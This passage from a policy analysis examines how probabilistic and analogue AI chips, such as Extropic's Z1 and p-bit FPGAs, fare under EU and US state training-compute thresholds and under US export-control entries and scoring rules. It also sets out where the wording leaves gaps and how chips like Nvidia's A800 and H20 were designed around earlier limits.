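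Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended law closely follows California's, and describes the states as acting in the absence of federal legislation. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also ties safety duties to cumulative training compute, but leaves the threshold to be set by government decree.

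### The case for counting "operations"

The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" comes from Executive Order 14110, which required developers to notify the government about models above its thresholds. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept its unit and its general threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher, advised the EU in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) to write "operations" without specifying a type, so that the threshold would work whatever arithmetic developers used. He noted that most AI training relied on floating-point numbers but that this could change. He published the advice in April 2024, and two months later the EU adopted the AI Act with floating-point operations as the unit.

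Heim also gave consistency with the American order as a reason, but his wording would cover more than the order did, because the order named two types of operation. His wording would clearly cover fixed-point arithmetic on an FPGA, but it might not cover an analogue chip like Z1. Heim describes training compute as the total number of mathematical operations that a processor executes. No processor executes the additions on such a chip, so a lawyer could still argue that there are no operations to count.

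Heim's broader case for compute thresholds is also weaker when the hardware changes. He argues that developers can't easily avoid a threshold by using less compute, because for a given architecture and algorithm this also makes the model less capable. Switching to a probabilistic machine changes both the architecture and the algorithm. If such machines ever train competitive models, a developer could reduce the compute that legally counts toward the threshold without making the model worse.

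Heim considers the AI Act's reference to hardware efficiency partly misplaced, since a more efficient chip makes a given amount of compute cheaper without changing what that compute can achieve. This is true of a faster GPU, but the reference may be useful for probabilistic chips because a p-bit update and a GPU multiplication can make very different contributions to a model.

The law firm Fenwick noticed a related problem with conventional hardware. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a language model of about 3 billion parameters that avoids matrix multiplication. Developers can therefore change what an operation contributes by changing the model's design, even if they still use GPUs.

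### Five ways to train a model

The table applies each unit literally to five cases, each assumed to involve a general-purpose model large enough for the count to matter. In the first two rows, the FPGA and the analogue chip do all the training, including the weight updates. In the experiments so far, a conventional processor did the weight updates.

| How the model was trained | EU: floating-point operations | California and New York: integer or floating-point operations | Heim's proposal: "operations" |
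|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA using only fixed-point arithmetic | not counted | counted | counted |
| Analogue chip that executes no arithmetic | not counted | not counted | uncertain |
| Hybrid training with an FPGA sampler | only the processor's floating-point work counted | both parts counted | both parts counted |
| Hybrid training with an analogue sampler | only the processor's floating-point work counted | only the processor's work counted | processor's work counted, sampling uncertain |
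| GPUs, for later use on a probabilistic chip | counted in full | counted in full | counted in full |

The FPGA case matters little in practice for now. Even if each flip counted as 80 operations, the 18-FPGA machine that the Santa Barbara laboratory built with Siemens would need about 4,000 years to reach the European threshold and 40,000 years to reach the American ones. Analogue chips, which the literal wording of the rules covers least, could reach these totals much sooner if Extropic builds the cluster it has announced.

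Hybrid training gives the developer some control over the operation count. In the digit experiment, the processor may have performed more floating-point operations on unconnected pairs of p-bits than the total estimated for all the sampling from the number of connections. A better program could have skipped the unconnected pairs without changing the trained network. If a threshold counted only the processor's work, the total would therefore depend heavily on how carefully the developer wrote the program.

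If a model is trained on GPUs, its training compute can be counted as usual, whatever chip runs it later. Extropic almost certainly trained its language model Z1T on conventional processors, and its best runs used about 5 million times less compute than the European threshold. If Extropic later retrained the model on Z1 chips, only that extra training would raise the questions above. The thresholds are based on training compute, so the energy that probabilistic chips might save when running a finished model makes no difference.

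A company that bought Z1 chips only to run someone else's model would not become a frontier developer under New York's law. The law excludes companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Thresholds are less straightforward to apply to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. Suppose a developer trains a large model on GPUs and uses its output to train a smaller model on probabilistic chips. The Commission's guidelines exclude the larger model's training compute from the smaller model's total, but include the compute used to generate private training data from the larger model. New York's original law would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own training compute cost more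 than $5 million, but the amended law has no such provision.

### Literal and purposive readings

Courts sometimes look beyond the literal meaning of a law. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on another part of the AI Act, sets out the usual methods of interpretation in EU law. Lawyers look at a provision's ordinary meaning, context and purpose. They also consider whether a reading is proportionate and whether it gives the law practical effect (*effet utile*).

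The wording leaves some room for a broader reading. The AI Act refers to an amount of computation "measured in floating point operations", and the state laws refer to a quantity of computing power. One can read the floating-point operation here as a unit of measurement, like horsepower for engines. The California Legislature's analysis similarly calls 10²⁶ floating-point operations "a measure of computational power". On this reading, an analogue chip could reach the threshold without executing any floating-point operations, because its work would be equivalent to some number of them.

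Unlike horsepower, the number of operations equivalent to a flip has no fixed definition. A company can reasonably object to a fine that depends on a conversion factor nobody had published before it trained the model. Counting every connection can also make p-bits appear to do much more work than a GPU for similar results. If the threshold is meant to identify capable models, this method could cover models far from the frontier.

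Context also favours a narrow reading of the European presumption. Annex XIII lets the Commission use cost, time or energy in place of FLOP when it designates a model, but Article 51 mentions only FLOP for the automatic presumption. This difference suggests that lawmakers meant to allow other measures only in the Commission's individual decisions. A court doesn't need to read the presumption broadly to make the law effective, because the Commission can still designate a capable model that the presumption doesn't cover.

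Under the strict reading, however, a company could train a language model on ordinary GPUs using only integers, and none of the work would count towards the European threshold. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this, so the Commission would have a good argument for including integer and fixed-point operations, which ordinary digital circuits perform and which can be counted much like FLOP. But Article 3 defines the unit explicitly, and a court might decide that only the legislature can correct it. It remains uncertain whether an FPGA's sampling counts in Europe.

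The Commission's case is much weaker for analogue chips because it would need both a broad reading of the unit and a conversion. The presumption probably doesn't apply to sampling on these chips.

A California court might count analogue operations toward the threshold despite the literal wording, because SB 53 requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. California also has no power to designate models, so it would have no other way to cover a dangerous model trained mostly on analogue chips. A court might still hesitate to add a third type of operation to a definition that names only two.

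New York's amended law has no such instruction, and its history could support either reading. Lawmakers replaced "computational operations" with a list of two types, which suggests they meant to exclude others. But they also rewrote most of the act to match California's, and may not have considered unusual hardware.

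## How the advanced-chip export rule would score a probabilistic chip

Export rules apply to the chip rather than the training run. The main American rule for AI chips is entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, which covers goods that companies may need a licence to export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the list and decides on licences. A related entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain chips controlled under 3A090.

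The entry scores a chip mainly by how fast it can multiply and add. It counts integer as well as floating-point arithmetic, so it includes the fixed-point sums that the European threshold may exclude. Analogue chips like Extropic's Z1 are harder to score. Z1 scores either zero or just enough to need a licence, depending on how one reads the entry.

### Which chips the entry covers

The text printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) applies to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach certain scores. A note names ten kinds of chip, starting with GPUs and TPUs. The list also includes field-programmable logic devices, such as the FPGAs in the Santa Barbara machines, and application-specific integrated circuits, which are chips designed for one purpose,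 like Z1. Another kind on the list is in-memory processors, which do arithmetic where they store the weights. Many of these add up electrical currents, much as Z1 does. A probabilistic chip's type therefore doesn't exempt it, and whether the rule covers it depends on its score.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt unless they score very high. This exemption covers gaming cards and could cover a probabilistic chip sold only for laboratory equipment. Z1 probably wouldn't qualify, since Extropic plans to sell it on server cards.

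Exporters need a licence to send controlled chips to China and several dozen other countries. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), the requirement also covers companies headquartered in China, even when their offices are elsewhere. In November 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations, with an exception for American companies operating there.

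### How the scoring works

The main score is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates the chip can do per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. If the two numbers being multiplied differ in bit length, the longer length is used. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

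Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it is half as fast, so the score is the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore accounts for precision, which simple operation counts ignore.

Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for tables in which half the numbers are zero, because the chip can skip the zeros. BIS ignores that figure and uses the speed for full tables. This provision applies only to chips that can process both kinds of table, so it wouldn't affect Z1, whose few connections per p-bit are fixed in the wiring.

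The second score is performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and a customer could link them together again. The two scores combine as follows:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
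| b.1 | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The two "b" paragraphs form a lower tier, and data-centre chips in it can qualify for an exception from the licence requirement.

These cut-offs date from a revision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), and the two main changes in 2026 concerned licensing. In January, BIS relaxed its policy on sales of some chips to China. In November, it issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule's summary describes new controls on data centres, new destinations, stricter presumptions for chip factories, and the formal end of an unenforced Biden-era rule, but no change to the cut-offs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new data-centre controls also use TPP, because they depend on the combined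 TPP of the chips that serve certain foreign customers. A chip with a TPP of zero would add nothing to that total.

### The digit-recognition FPGA

The scores for p-bit hardware here are original estimates. For the Santa Barbara digit network, multiplying the multiply-accumulates in each sweep by the sweeps per second gives:

60,808 × 15 million ≈ 0.91 trillion multiply-accumulates a second

TPP = 2 × 0.91 × 10 bits ≈ 18

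The weights have 10 bits and the p-bit states have one. The rule uses the longer length, so the bit length is 10. The score is still about a ninetieth of the lowest cut-off.

An exporter would probably never do this calculation, because an FPGA leaves the factory without a circuit loaded on it. BIS assumes a chip's peak rate is the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its published specifications. The manufacturer of the Alveo U250 card used in the experiment claims 33.3 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 266. That is 15 times the p-bit circuit's score but a sixth of the lowest cut-off.

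Using the claimed peak makes sense for a chip that its owner can rewire, since the same card could later run an ordinary neural network. But it also means that loading a much better p-bit circuit after export wouldn't change the card's score. Linking cards together wouldn't change it either, because BIS adds up the processing units on one integrated circuit, and 4A090 applies to a computer only if it contains a chip that is over the limit. The Santa Barbara laboratory's machine with a million p-bits would count as 18 separate FPGAs.

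### Z1

Counting each of Z1's 2.1 million couplings in both directions, at 50 million updates a second, gives:

4.27 million × 50 million ≈ 214 trillion multiply-accumulates a second

TPP = 2 × 214 × 4 bits ≈ 1,700

The bit length of 4 is an assumption, and the score depends heavily on it. With 3-bit weights, Z1 would score about 1,300 and fall below every cut-off. With 6-bit weights, it would score about 2,600, and it would need 12-bit weights to pass 4,800. An analogue circuit has no bit length in the usual sense, because it represents a weight as a current. BIS would have to decide whether to use the length of the digital number that sets the current or the precision the circuit achieves.

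The update rate is easier to determine for export purposes than for training compute. TPP is a theoretical peak, so pauses to load weights and slower speeds in practice would not lower the score. If BIS takes the rate from the specifications, as it does for other chips, it would use Extropic's advertised figure of over 50 MHz.

| Chip | Bit length | TPP | Performance density | Controlled as a data-centre chip? |
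|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network's circuit | 10 | 18 | not needed | no |
| Same FPGA at its claimed peak | 8 | 266 | not needed | no |
| Z1, connections counted | 4 (assumed) | 1,700 | at least 11.9, or none | depends on the manufacturing process |
| Z1, connections not counted | none | 0 | 0 | no |
| Nvidia H200 | 8 | 15,800 | 19 | yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 8 | 36,000 | over 20 | yes |

The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H200's. Even on the count that favours Z1, the B200's TPP is about 21 times Z1's. The gap in useful work is probably larger, because counting connections tends to overstate the work p-bits do.

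A TPP of 1,700 is so close to the cut-off that Extropic could easily get below it. If the company limited the chip to 46 million updates a second and advertised that figure, the score would fall to about 1,570, and 3A090 would no longer apply. By contrast, three Z1 chips sold as a single integrated circuit would score about 5,100, enough to require a licence whatever their density, but sixteen separately packaged chips on a server card would still be scored individually.

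If Z1 did need a licence, it might be harder to export to China than a far more powerful GPU. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips like the H200. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared in January 2026. Z1 easily meets the TPP limit, but customers can't get it until 2027, so an application to export it to China would still face a presumption of denial. The policy also requires an independent American laboratory to confirm each chip's TPP, which no laboratory could do for Z1 until BIS had decided how to calculate it.

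### Whether an analogue sum is a multiply-accumulate

The 3A090 notes define a multiply-accumulate as D = A × B + C. In a p-bit, A is a weight, B is the state of a neighbour, and C is the total from the other neighbours. The mathematics fits, and Extropic's own engineers call the circuit an analogue multiply-accumulate. BIS also included in-memory processors in its list of chips, which suggests it didn't expect every controlled chip to calculate like a GPU.

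The entry's opening words, however, support a low score because they require a "digital" processing unit. Z1's p-bits take one of two values, so their outputs are digital in a sense, but an analogue circuit does the addition. Extropic could argue that the only digital processing on the chip is the logic that loads weights and reads out states, which would score close to zero.

The original version of the entry, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), had a separate paragraph for analogue computing units. It multiplied their operations per second by a fixed 8 instead of a bit length. The notes gave spintronic devices as an example, a category that includes the magnetic junctions some laboratories use as p-bits. In 2023, BIS removed the four paragraphs that divided chips into digital, analogue and mixed types and replaced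 them with the current TPP test.

A lawyer for an exporter would argue that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knew how to cover analogue chips and chose to stop. BIS could answer that it was only simplifying, since it said in its response to public comments that it had changed the text "to simplify the calculations required", and the whole revision was meant to tighten the controls. The exporter has the better argument, because an agency's general purpose doesn't easily override the word "digital" in the entry itself. Extropic could ask BIS to classify Z1 before selling it abroad, which would settle the matter for that chip without a new rule.

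The 2022 version would probably not have covered Z1, for a different reason. It applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Even an efficient link, using one picojoule (10⁻¹² joules) per bit, would need about 5 watts at that rate, and Z1 uses less than one watt in total.

### Why the type of transistor matters

Performance density counts only the area of logic chips with non-planar transistors. In a planar transistor, current flows through a flat layer at the surface of the silicon. In the most common non-planar design, the FinFET, current flows through a thin upright fin with the control electrode wrapped around three sides. This allows the transistor to be smaller without leaking too much current. Most manufacturers switched to fins at the generation called 16 or 14 nanometres, but factories still make large numbers of planar chips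 on older processes.

If Z1 has non-planar transistors, its density is at least 11.9, because it has a TPP of 1,700 and measures less than 12 millimetres a side, which gives an area below 144 square millimetres. That density is twice the cut-off in paragraph a.2, so Z1 would fall in the upper tier. To avoid both tiers with the same TPP, the chip would have to cover about 530 square millimetres.

If Z1 has only planar transistors, none of its area counts, so the density formula would divide by zero. The most sensible reading is that the density test doesn't apply, since BIS designed it for advanced manufacturing. The only remaining cut-off would be a TPP of 4,800, nearly three times Z1's score. Two chips with identical p-bits, speed and output could therefore have different legal status if only one of them used non-planar transistors.

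Leaving out planar chips does little harm for GPUs, because their arithmetic circuits need small, efficient transistors. A planar GPU with a high TPP would be large and use a great deal of power. Probabilistic chips may be less limited in this way. The magnetic p-bit chip from Tohoku University and NIST, a small test chip, uses a 130-nanometre process. It is unknown whether a large, fast p-bit machine would be practical on such a process, but if it were, it could have nearly three times Z1's TPP before 3A090 applied.

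Combining planar and non-planar transistors in one package could raise a chip's performance density without making it better at sampling. Suppose Extropic packaged a planar sampling chip with a TPP of 1,700 alongside a non-planar controller chip of 10 square millimetres. The rule would count the sampler's TPP but divide it by the controller's area alone, giving a density of 170, almost nine times that of an H200.

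### The A800 and H800

Companies have already designed chips to fit just outside this entry. The 2022 version controlled a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and met the 600-gigabyte link speed. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange results constantly, so BIS had reason to think slow links would make a chip much less useful.

Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. By November 2022, a month after BIS announced the controls, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a link speed of 400. In 2023 it made the same change to the newer H100 to produce the H800. The A800 and H800 could both be exported without a licence.

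| Chip | Link speed, gigabytes a second | TPP | Controlled for China from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | October 2022 |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | late 2023 |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | October 2022 |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | late 2023 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | April 2025 |

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test and added performance density because it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. The new rule took effect on 17 November, about 13 months after the first. BIS explained the change in the January 2025 version of *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

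The delay had lasting effects because a new export rule doesn't bring back chips already exported. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

Nvidia then designed the H20 around the new limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 cut-off in paragraph b.1, and because the chip is large, its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 cut-off in paragraph b.2. Its arithmetic is slow, but it has fast memory, which neither score measures and which helps a great deal when running trained language models. The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025.

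### How quickly BIS could respond to probabilistic chips

The law itself causes little delay. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and wait for comments, so BIS can put a change into force before taking comments. It issued a new version of 3A090 on 16 January 2025, found a mistake in the licence table, and had a correction in effect by 11 February.

Noticing a problem and deciding to act take much longer. BIS took a year to act on the A800, which was an easy case because its manufacturer was famous, its specifications were public, and BIS could compare it directly with a chip it already controlled. Other gaps have lasted far longer. In 2009, BIS advised that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, and it substantially narrowed that position only in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing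 Capabilities* (2026).

BIS would have no comparable product to measure a probabilistic chip against. It could revive the 2022 wording on analogue units fairly quickly, but to set a sensible cut-off it would need evidence of how much sampling can replace a given amount of GPU arithmetic. BIS said it acted in 2023 because the uncontrolled chips could train models nearly as well as the controlled ones. P-bit machines are nowhere near that, so by the same standard BIS has no reason to act yet. If they reached it, the A800 and H800 suggest that foreign buyers would have at least a year to stock up.

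## Older export entries, end-use rules and controls on chip manufacture

A chip that scores below the cut-offs in 3A090 may still need an export licence. Some older entries on the Commerce Control List describe a machine by how it works instead of how fast it multiplies. Other rules depend on the buyer or the intended use, and a rule from January 2025 depends on the manufacturing process.

### Neural computers

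Entry 4A004 covers three unusual kinds of computer, including the "neural computer". It sets no minimum speed, so it applies to even the smallest machine that fits the description. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines neural computers as devices designed or modified to mimic a neuron or a collection of neurons, and distinguished by a "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" among many components, "based on previous data". Britain's control list has the same definition because both governments take it from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries agree on which goods to control.

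A p-bit machine that trains a Boltzmann network seems to fit much of this. Researchers often call a unit that follows the p-bit equations a "binary stochastic neuron". The hardware holds an adjustable weight for every connection, and the training data determine how the weights change. The number of connections can also change, because setting a weight to zero in effect removes a connection.

In hybrid training, a conventional processor changes the weights. The FPGA in the Santa Barbara digit experiment had no circuit for calculating a correction. But the phrase "hardware capability" suggests a machine that learns by itself, as some neuromorphic chips do by strengthening or weakening their connections as signals pass through them.

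Hybrid p-bit machines are probably outside the entry. BIS could argue that the FPGA and the processor together form one computer, which does change its weights in response to data, but the same is true of any laptop or GPU server that trains a neural network. Nvidia sold A100s to Chinese customers without a licence until 2022, and BIS had to write a new entry to stop those sales. If a GPU server is not a neural computer, it is hard to see why a hybrid p-bit machine would be one. The hybrid machine does resemble a network of neurons more closely, since each p-bit is a separate physical unit, but that satisfies only the first half of the definition.

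A fairly small design change could bring these machines within the definition. If the FPGA updated the weights itself, as Niazi and colleagues suggested, it would have the hardware capability that the definition describes. Because 4A004 has no speed threshold, a small digit-recognition chip that updated its own weights might need a licence for China, even if a cluster of a billion p-bits that relied on a separate processor for those updates might not.

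The other two kinds of computer in 4A004 fit less well. A "systolic array computer" lets its user dynamically control the flow and modification of data at the level of logic gates, which could describe an FPGA. But another entry sets specific cut-offs for FPGAs, which would have little purpose if every computer built from FPGAs already needed a licence. An "optical computer" represents data with light and computes with directly coupled optical devices. Some light-based Ising machines might qualify, although many cannot draw the samples that training needs.

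For each entry, the control list gives a reason for control, and a separate country chart shows where that reason requires a licence. Entry 4A004 is controlled for national security, under a column that requires a licence for China and many other countries but not for most close American allies. An exception for shipments worth up to $5,000 does not apply to China. Software for developing neural computers falls under a stricter column, which covers nearly every country except Canada, though some exceptions apply. The export rules do not cover designs that researchers have already published.

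### FPGAs and ordinary computers

Entry 3A001 covers many kinds of electronic component. Item a.9 once listed neural-network chips, but the eCFR now marks it as "Reserved", so it has no content. A chip like Extropic's Z1 might have fitted the old item better than it fits any current one.

Item a.7 still covers FPGAs. An FPGA is covered if it has more than 700 digital inputs and outputs, or if its high-speed links can together send at least 500 gigabits a second in one direction. Twenty links at 25 gigabits a second would be enough. Large data-centre FPGAs often have dozens of such links, so the chip in the digit experiment is probably covered, even though its TPP is far too low for 3A090. If so, exporting it to China would require a licence. For many other countries in the same column of the chart, exporters can use a licence exception that is not available for neural computers.

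This test measures how much data can enter and leave an FPGA. That has some relevance to probabilistic computing, because the links between chips limited the speed of the 18-FPGA machine with a million p-bits. But the test applies equally to an FPGA in a telephone network, and it does not apply to Z1, whose wiring is fixed. The entry also controls fast analogue-to-digital converters, but only those with a resolution of at least 8 bits, and a p-bit outputs only one bit.

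Entry 4A003 covers digital computers with an adjusted peak performance above 70 trillion weighted operations a second. This score counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers with at least 64 bits, so a p-bit machine's sampling adds nothing to it. The host processor counts, but one desktop processor scores far below the threshold.

| Entry | What it tests | Would it cover p-bit hardware? | Licence needed for China? |
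|---|---|---|---|
| 4A003, digital computers | 64-bit floating-point speed | no, sampling scores zero | yes, above the cut-off |
| 4A004, neural computers | hardware that changes its own connections | probably not in hybrid training, plausibly if the chip updates its own weights | yes |
| 3A001.a.7, FPGAs | inputs, outputs and link speed | large FPGAs, whatever circuit they run | yes |
| 4A994, lesser computers | several tests, including a very low 64-bit speed | the conventional host computer | generally no |
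| 4A906, quantum computers | number and quality of qubits | no | yes |

### Quantum computers as a precedent

The quantum entry shows that regulators can control a new kind of machine without converting its work into ordinary arithmetic. The entry's basic unit is the physical qubit, a two-level quantum system that can be in a combination of both levels. The United States added the entry in September 2024, and the European Union added similar controls in 2025.

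Counting qubits alone would be misleading, because errors can ruin a calculation. Entry 4A906 therefore combines the number of qubits with the error rate of a C-NOT gate, a basic operation that flips one qubit depending on the state of another. The eCFR gives these limits:

| Number of qubits | Controlled if the average C-NOT error is at most |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
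| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | any error |

A 150-qubit machine needs a licence if its error is 0.05%, but not if it is 0.5%. The qubit count includes only qubits that the machine can fully control, connect to one another and use for general quantum computation. Related items cover qubit chips, control and measurement devices, software and technical knowledge. The licence requirement applies worldwide, with an exception for certain countries.

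A note to 4A906 states that the entry does not apply to "adiabatic (or annealing) quantum computers". This excludes D-Wave's recent machines, which have more than 4,000 qubits, twice the number at which the entry's error limit no longer applies. A limit on gate error would make little sense for an annealer anyway, since it doesn't run a sequence of gates. The exclusion matters here because annealers can also supply samples for training Boltzmann machines. The objection to p-bit machines under the neural-computer entry would apply equally to annealers used this way.

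A comparable entry for p-bits would be harder to draft in one respect. Quantum engineers had gate error as a standard measure of quality. P-bit engineers can measure speed in flips per second, but they have no equally settled measure of how closely a large machine's samples match the Boltzmann distribution.

### Rules about end use and end users

Some export rules depend on what the buyer will do with a product. They cover items "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), including goods in or from the United States and many foreign goods made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* sets out the most relevant of these rules. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of a listed use, which the regulations define to include awareness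 that the use is highly probable.

The first use concerns supercomputers in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence to supply many kinds of chips and computers for building, running or repairing one, including FPGAs under 3A001, neural computers under 4A004 and even the ordinary computers in 4A994. Applications for China generally face a presumption of denial. An FPGA card for drawing p-bit samples would therefore need a licence, whatever the card's TPP, if the exporter knew that a Chinese laboratory would install it in a supercomputer.

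This rule depends on the performance of the whole machine, whatever each chip's own score. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ floating-point operations a second) with 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 Nvidia H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. A cluster made only of p-bit chips would perform no floating-point operations, so it would not be a supercomputer under this definition. A hybrid cluster could be one if its conventional processors were powerful enough.

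Z1 may also be outside the range of products covered by the supercomputer rule, which applies only to items in certain entries on the control list. One of these entries, 3A991, covers many less powerful chips, but whether it covers Z1 could again depend on how BIS counts Z1's operations. If no entry fits, Z1 belongs to a residual class called EAR99, which the rule doesn't cover.

The rule on advanced chip factories covers any item subject to the EAR, so it does not have this gap. A company needs a licence to supply any such item if it knows the item will help develop or produce chips at a Chinese facility that makes advanced ones. P-bit machines are good at optimisation, and chip design and factory scheduling involve many optimisation problems. If a leading Chinese chipmaker wanted a Z1 card for such work, Extropic could need a licence even if the card scored zero under 3A090.

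BIS can also notify a company that a particular export to a particular buyer needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in one of the listed uses. The notice can be oral if a written version follows within two working days. Nvidia received such a notice in April 2025 for the H20, even though the chip was below the 3A090 cut-offs. The notice cited the risk that buyers would use the chip in a Chinese supercomputer.

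A letter to Extropic could take effect without anyone deciding whether an analogue sum is a multiply-accumulate. BIS would still have to know about the chip, the buyer and the risk beforehand, and connect the sale to one of the listed uses, which would be difficult if the buyer wanted a standalone p-bit cluster.

Other rules depend mainly on the buyer. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, lists restrictions on military users, military-intelligence users and companies on the Entity List, a register of organisations that the US government considers a risk. Exports to many listed companies require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including probabilistic chips. The military-user rule is narrower because, for some destinations, it covers only the products on its own list.

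Unusual hardware affects buyer-based rules the least of any export controls, but these rules are easy to evade. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in January 2025 that Chinese organisations had persistently used intermediaries and shell companies to get advanced chips. For a GPU, a high score alerts the exporter even if the buyer seems harmless. An exporter of a probabilistic chip with no score would have to rely much more on what it could find out about the buyer. If a Chinese company built its own p-bit machine from published papers, there might be no American export to control.

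### The January 2025 foundry rule

A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed. It may not know how fast a finished chip will be, because performance is hard to work out from a design file and contracts sometimes forbid the foundry to analyse the file. The Bureau of Industry and Security was concerned that a designer could describe a powerful AI chip as something harmless, so it wrote a rule based on properties that manufacturers can check.

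Under the rule, a foundry must presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090, and is meant for data centres, if it uses a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one. The presumption also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors. It applies to companies that package and test chips as well, but not to other exporters. The foundry or packaging company can overcome it in three ways:

1. An approved or authorised designer states the chip's TPP and performance density, and they are below the upper-tier cut-offs.
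2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company confirms the same thing.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, but not Extropic. At first, almost any designer based in Taiwan or one of several dozen mostly allied countries could also qualify if the foundry reported on it to BIS every quarter. Under the rule as issued, a designer had to apply for approval to keep this status after 13 April 2026, and the status would end 180 days after the application.

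Z1 would fall well below the 30-billion-transistor limit, even on an advanced 16-nanometre process. The estimated transistor count under the rule is the chip's area multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimetre. Z1 covers less than 144 square millimetres, and a 16-nanometre process fits roughly 30 million transistors into each, so the estimate would be at most about 4.3 billion. Reaching 30 billion would take a process that fits more than 208 million into each square millimetre, which only the newest can do.

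Overcoming the presumption doesn't exempt a chip from 3A090. If BIS counted Z1's connections and the chip had non-planar transistors, its TPP and performance density could still put it in the upper tier. But the foundry would no longer have to assume that the chip was controlled, so Extropic or another exporter would have to notice that it was.

The presumption affects probabilistic hardware very differently depending on the technology:

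| Chip | Process | Does the presumption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA in the digit experiment | 16 nm, non-planar | yes, but its maker, Xilinx, belongs to AMD, an approved designer whose datasheet can overcome it |
| Santa Barbara's projected chip | 7 nm, design study only | yes, until someone confirms the transistor count |
| Magnetic p-bit chip from Tohoku and NIST | 130 nm | no |
| Z1 | "mature", size not stated | no, if it is planar and older than 16/14 nm |

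### Chips from mature factories

Extropic presents its independence from advanced factories as a major advantage. On 29 July, Extropic (2026) announced that its chips could be made on mature nodes (older manufacturing processes) and that they get more computation from "orders of magnitude fewer transistors" than digital chips. The company has made versions of its X0 test chip at two factories, which suggests that the basic circuits do not depend on one manufacturer's process.

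The announcement doesn't give a node size for Z1, and "mature" has no fixed meaning. Many people use it for processes of 28 nanometres and above, which have planar transistors. Others also include 16- and 14-nanometre processes, which are more than ten years old but still count as advanced under the foundry rule. Extropic plans to manufacture in the United States, but that doesn't show whether Z1 will have planar transistors, because some American factories make non-planar chips of about this generation.

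If Z1 is planar and its node is older than 16/14 nanometres, the foundry would have no reason under the January 2025 US rule to presume that the chip needs a licence or to report on its designer. Under 3A090, only the TPP limit of 4,800 would still apply.

The effect on China's own production could matter more. American controls on chipmaking equipment and factories aim mainly at advanced chips, and China already has many factories for older ones. Those factories might be able to make a chip like Z1 without ASML's most advanced machines or a contract with TSMC. A Chinese company would still need the circuit designs, the software and a training method that worked at scale, but the narrow supply chain for advanced chips would no longer be a major obstacle.

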